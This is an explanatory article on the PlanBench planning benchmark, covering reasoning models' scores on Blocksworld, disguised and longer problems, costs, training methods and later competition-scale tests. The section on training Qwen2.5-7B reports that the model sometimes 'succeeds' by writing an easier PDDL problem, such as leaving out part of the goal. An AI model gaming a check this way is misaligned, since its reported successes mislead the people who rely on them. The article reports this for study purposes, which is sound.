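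*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports that o1-preview solved 587 of the 600 Blocksworld problems (97.8%) without being shown a solved example. The best earlier model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, had solved 376. On Mystery Blocksworld, where no earlier model had reached 5%, o1-preview solved 317 (52.8%). The group's follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, reports that o1-preview also solved 94% of Logistics problems and 52% of disguised Logistics problems. GPT-4's best result on plain Logistics problems was 14%.

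The smaller model, o1-mini, did slightly worse than LLaMA 3.1 405B on the plain problems, with 340 correct plans. But it solved 115 of the Mystery problems, while LLaMA solved 5. Its advantage on the disguised problems therefore can't have come from being better at Blocksworld in general. OpenAI had disclosed little about how the models worked. The Arizona group guessed that o1 was a modified GPT-4o that had learned, through reinforcement learning, which reasoning steps tend to lead to correct answers.

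The Mystery wording had been public for some time, so o1 might have seen it in training. To check, the group made a new disguise from random strings, which o1-preview could not have seen before. The model solved 224 of the 600 problems (37.3%), down from 52.8% with the Mystery wording. The drop does not establish that o1-preview had memorized the older disguise, because the new prompts also changed format and gave complete PDDL descriptions of the rules and the problem.

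The grading also changed slightly. Earlier models had to answer in the required format, but o1-preview sometimes didn't, so the group used GPT-4o mini to translate o1-preview's answers into PDDL before checking them. This may have prevented some formatting failures of the kind that lowered older models' scores, but hardly enough to explain a rise from under 5% to over 50%.

### Longer problems and impossible ones

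The original 600 problems need 2 to 16 steps. The group made 110 larger ones, with 6 to 20 blocks and optimal plans of 20 to 40 steps. o1-preview solved 26 of these larger problems (23.6%), mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 steps.

The extra chances for error in longer plans do not fully explain so low a score. Every original problem takes at least two steps. If o1-preview always wrote the shortest possible plan and had the same chance of error at every step, its 97.8% success rate on those problems would mean that it got two steps in a row right at least 97.8% of the time. It would then get a 40-step plan right at least 0.978²⁰ of the time, or about 64%. The real score was far lower, so o1-preview must have made more errors per step on the larger problems.

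One possible reason is that there were more blocks to track. Another is a limit on thinking time. The amount of reasoning o1-preview produced leveled off as problems got longer, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped it, which would have artificially lowered the score.

They also tested whether o1-preview could tell when no plan exists. They took 100 of the original problems and made each goal unreachable by adding one fact to it, for instance by requiring both orange on red and red on orange. The model correctly called 27 of the 100 impossible. In 19 cases it returned an empty plan without explanation, which the group counted as wrong because an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds. In the other 54 it wrote a full plan that could not work.

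When names were replaced with random strings, o1-preview recognized only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models almost never said that a problem had no solution, even when that was true. Recognizing an impossible goal is useful in itself. For example, a security analyst may want to know that no sequence of actions lets an attacker into a network.

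### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) also tested R1 in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, the journal version of the o1 study. The scores below are percentages from the leaderboard in *LLMs and Planning*, a copy of the group's code repository. None of the prompts included a solved example.

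| Problems | LLaMA 3.1 405B | o1-mini | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.6 | 56.6 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.8 | 19.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 |
| Randomized Mystery Blocksworld | – | 3.5 | 37.3 | 25.8 |
| 110 longer problems | – | 10.0 | 23.6 | 53.6 |

R1 did worse than o1-preview on both sets of problems with disguised names, but more than twice as well on the longer problems. Handling strange names and long plans therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, and a single "planning score" would hide the difference.

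### What the answers cost

At September 2024 prices, 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, $1.80 with GPT-4 and $0.44 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI billed for o1's hidden reasoning, which users could not read or limit. The Arizona group spent $1,897.55 on its o1 experiments in less than a week.

On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds for a plain problem, 83 for a Mystery problem and 111 for one with random strings. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses its own Blocksworld puzzles, reports that another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, also needed substantially more tokens (short pieces of text) to solve disguised puzzles than plain ones. A disguised puzzle typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

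Fast Downward, which needs about a quarter of a second per problem, ran on a personal computer at practically no cost. It also guarantees that its plans are correct. So there is no practical reason to use a reasoning model for Blocksworld itself. However, this comparison leaves out the work of writing the problem in PDDL, which the planner requires. A language model can start from a description in English.

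Cheaper models could also make up some of the difference by trying repeatedly. For the price of one answer from o1-preview, a user could get about 95 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and use a validator to find one that works. In a case study in the journal version, other ways of spending the same money did as well as o1. In the group's earlier tests, error messages from a validator helped GPT-4 repair most of its failed Blocksworld plans and raised the success rate in Logistics to 70%. Neither approach is likely to help much on the disguised problems, where Sonnet solved none without an example and GPT-4 could repair few of its plans.

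### Training on PlanBench

The other way to combine a language model with a planner is to have the model write the PDDL and leave the planning to the planner. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to do this without any human-written examples. The model reads a problem in English and writes the rules and the instance in PDDL, then Fast Downward tries to solve it. If this fails, the model uses the error messages to repair the PDDL. The model also learns to predict whether the planner will succeed, and its reward depends partly on that prediction.

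The trained system solved 98% of problems in Blocksworld, 71% in Mystery, 58% in Logistics and 56% in Gripper, a domain that was not part of the original PlanBench. It averaged 70.8%, compared with 35.5% for LLM+P, an earlier method in which GPT-4o, without this training, translates the problem for a planner.

These percentages are not comparable to o1-preview's because a planner did the searching, so they mainly measure translation. They also include some false successes. The planner receives only the PDDL, so a model can succeed by writing an easier problem than the one it was given, for example by leaving out part of the goal. Zhang and colleagues put the success rate on the problems as stated at 66.3%, so about one in sixteen of the counted successes was false.

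In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) used PlanBench's generator to make 9,132 new Blocksworld problems with 3 to 12 blocks, to test whether a model plans better if it also learns from mistakes. They let the model explore, used a validator to mark the branches that failed, and trained the model to go back to the last point from which the problem could still be solved. The training problems took up to 16 steps, and the 2,740 test problems included much longer ones. The model's success rate on the test was 13 percentage points higher than that of a model given ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only correct plans.

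Other researchers still use the fixed set. For example, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) uses the same 600 problems to test a method in which a model criticizes its own plans.

### Competition problems with hundreds of blocks

Corrêa and colleagues built a much harder test than PlanBench. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and the plans can run to more than 1,000 steps.

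Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. VAL checked the plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. The researchers ran three classical planners on the same tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's track for finding valid plans of any length.

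The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45. The disguised versions replace every name with a random string, which does not change the planner's scores.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
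| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners. GPT-5 roughly matched LAMA, a common baseline planner, which solved 204 tasks. DeepSeek R1 solved 157, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Models struggled to move four blocks in 2022 and 2023, but GPT-5 later produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps.

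The ranking at the top depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead Gemini by 211 to 201. Gemini did best where the same pattern of actions repeats many times, but it solved only about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu. Small differences may be noise, since Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with disguised names than with the real ones. It is therefore safer to describe Gemini as competitive with the best planners than as better than them.

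The disguised tasks give direct evidence on whether models plan or recall. GPT-5's total fell by about a quarter and R1's by about two fifths, so familiar names still helped them considerably. Gemini's fell by under 6%. It also used far more reasoning tokens without the names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognized four of the disguised domains from their structure (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never recognized the other four. The disguise lowered its total by 7 in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its score had depended on recognition, the drop should have been smaller in the domains it recognized. These are small numbers, but they give no sign that Gemini needed to recognize a domain to plan in it.

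The tasks were also new, so a model that recognized the domain could recall a method but not a finished plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This always works and needs little search, but it is hard to carry out for hundreds of steps without losing track of a block. The plans can be longer than necessary, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

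The planners also used far less computing power. Each ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, while R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips. The study therefore compares what the planners and the models can solve under their usual conditions. Nobody has compared them with equal computing power.

### PlanBench in the AI Index

PlanBench reached a wider audience through the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) listed "Complex reasoning remains a challenge" among its twelve main findings and said that models "still struggle with complex reasoning benchmarks like PlanBench". The full *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) based this on o1-preview's scores on the plain, disguised (Mystery) and longer problems. The claim was fair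 for early 2025, but it depended on the disguised and longer problems, because o1-preview solved nearly all of the plain ones.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still has a section called "PlanBench", but its data come from an earlier version of the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The section describes PlanBench as having up to 45 tasks per domain and reports scores for Childsnack, Miconic and other domains that PlanBench does not contain. In the previous edition, o1-preview solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems, while in the 2026 edition the newer GPT-5 solved 21 of 45. The problems in the 2026 edition are far larger, so the lower score does not show that models became worse at planning.

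PlanBench is also easy to confuse with two 2026 benchmarks that have similar names. *PlanBench-XL* tests agents that must choose among many software tools, some of which the testers have blocked. *PlanBench-V* tests how well models that process images understand planning maps. Neither is a version of PlanBench, and their scores don't measure performance on Blocksworld.

### What the fixed set can still measure

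The plain Blocksworld problems no longer separate the best models. The gap between o1-preview and R1 is about 8 problems out of 600, small enough to be due to chance. Differences in testing can change a model's score by more than that. Obadinma and Zhu report 89% for R1 on plain Blocksworld, ten points below its leaderboard score.

The problems have also been public for years, so a model may have seen them, or thousands like them, during training. Valmeekam and colleagues say that a score on a fixed set can only be an upper bound on a model's ability. Newly generated instances guard against memorized answers, but a developer can still train a model on any number of similar problems from the same generator. Fine-tuning had already raised GPT-3's score sharply in 2023.

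Low scores are still informative, because a model that fails on five blocks despite all this exposure has a real weakness. Small models often do fail, so the set remains useful for comparing training methods. Stanford's AIMS lab, which publishes PlanBench prompts, answers and grades for 11,076 items, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. Comparing results on the same problems under different names also remains useful, because each model serves as its own baseline. Even R1 solved fewer than half of the problems in either renamed version.

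Much of PlanBench has hardly been used in this later work. The group's regular retests cover only plan generation, one of the eight test cases. Cost-optimal planning would be an obvious next step, since a model that solves nearly every problem by first moving all the blocks to the table would do much worse on it.

The newest model on the group's leaderboard is R1, from January 2025. Researchers have tested later models on problems taken from PlanBench or based on it, but there appear to be no published PlanBench scores for the leading models of late 2026.
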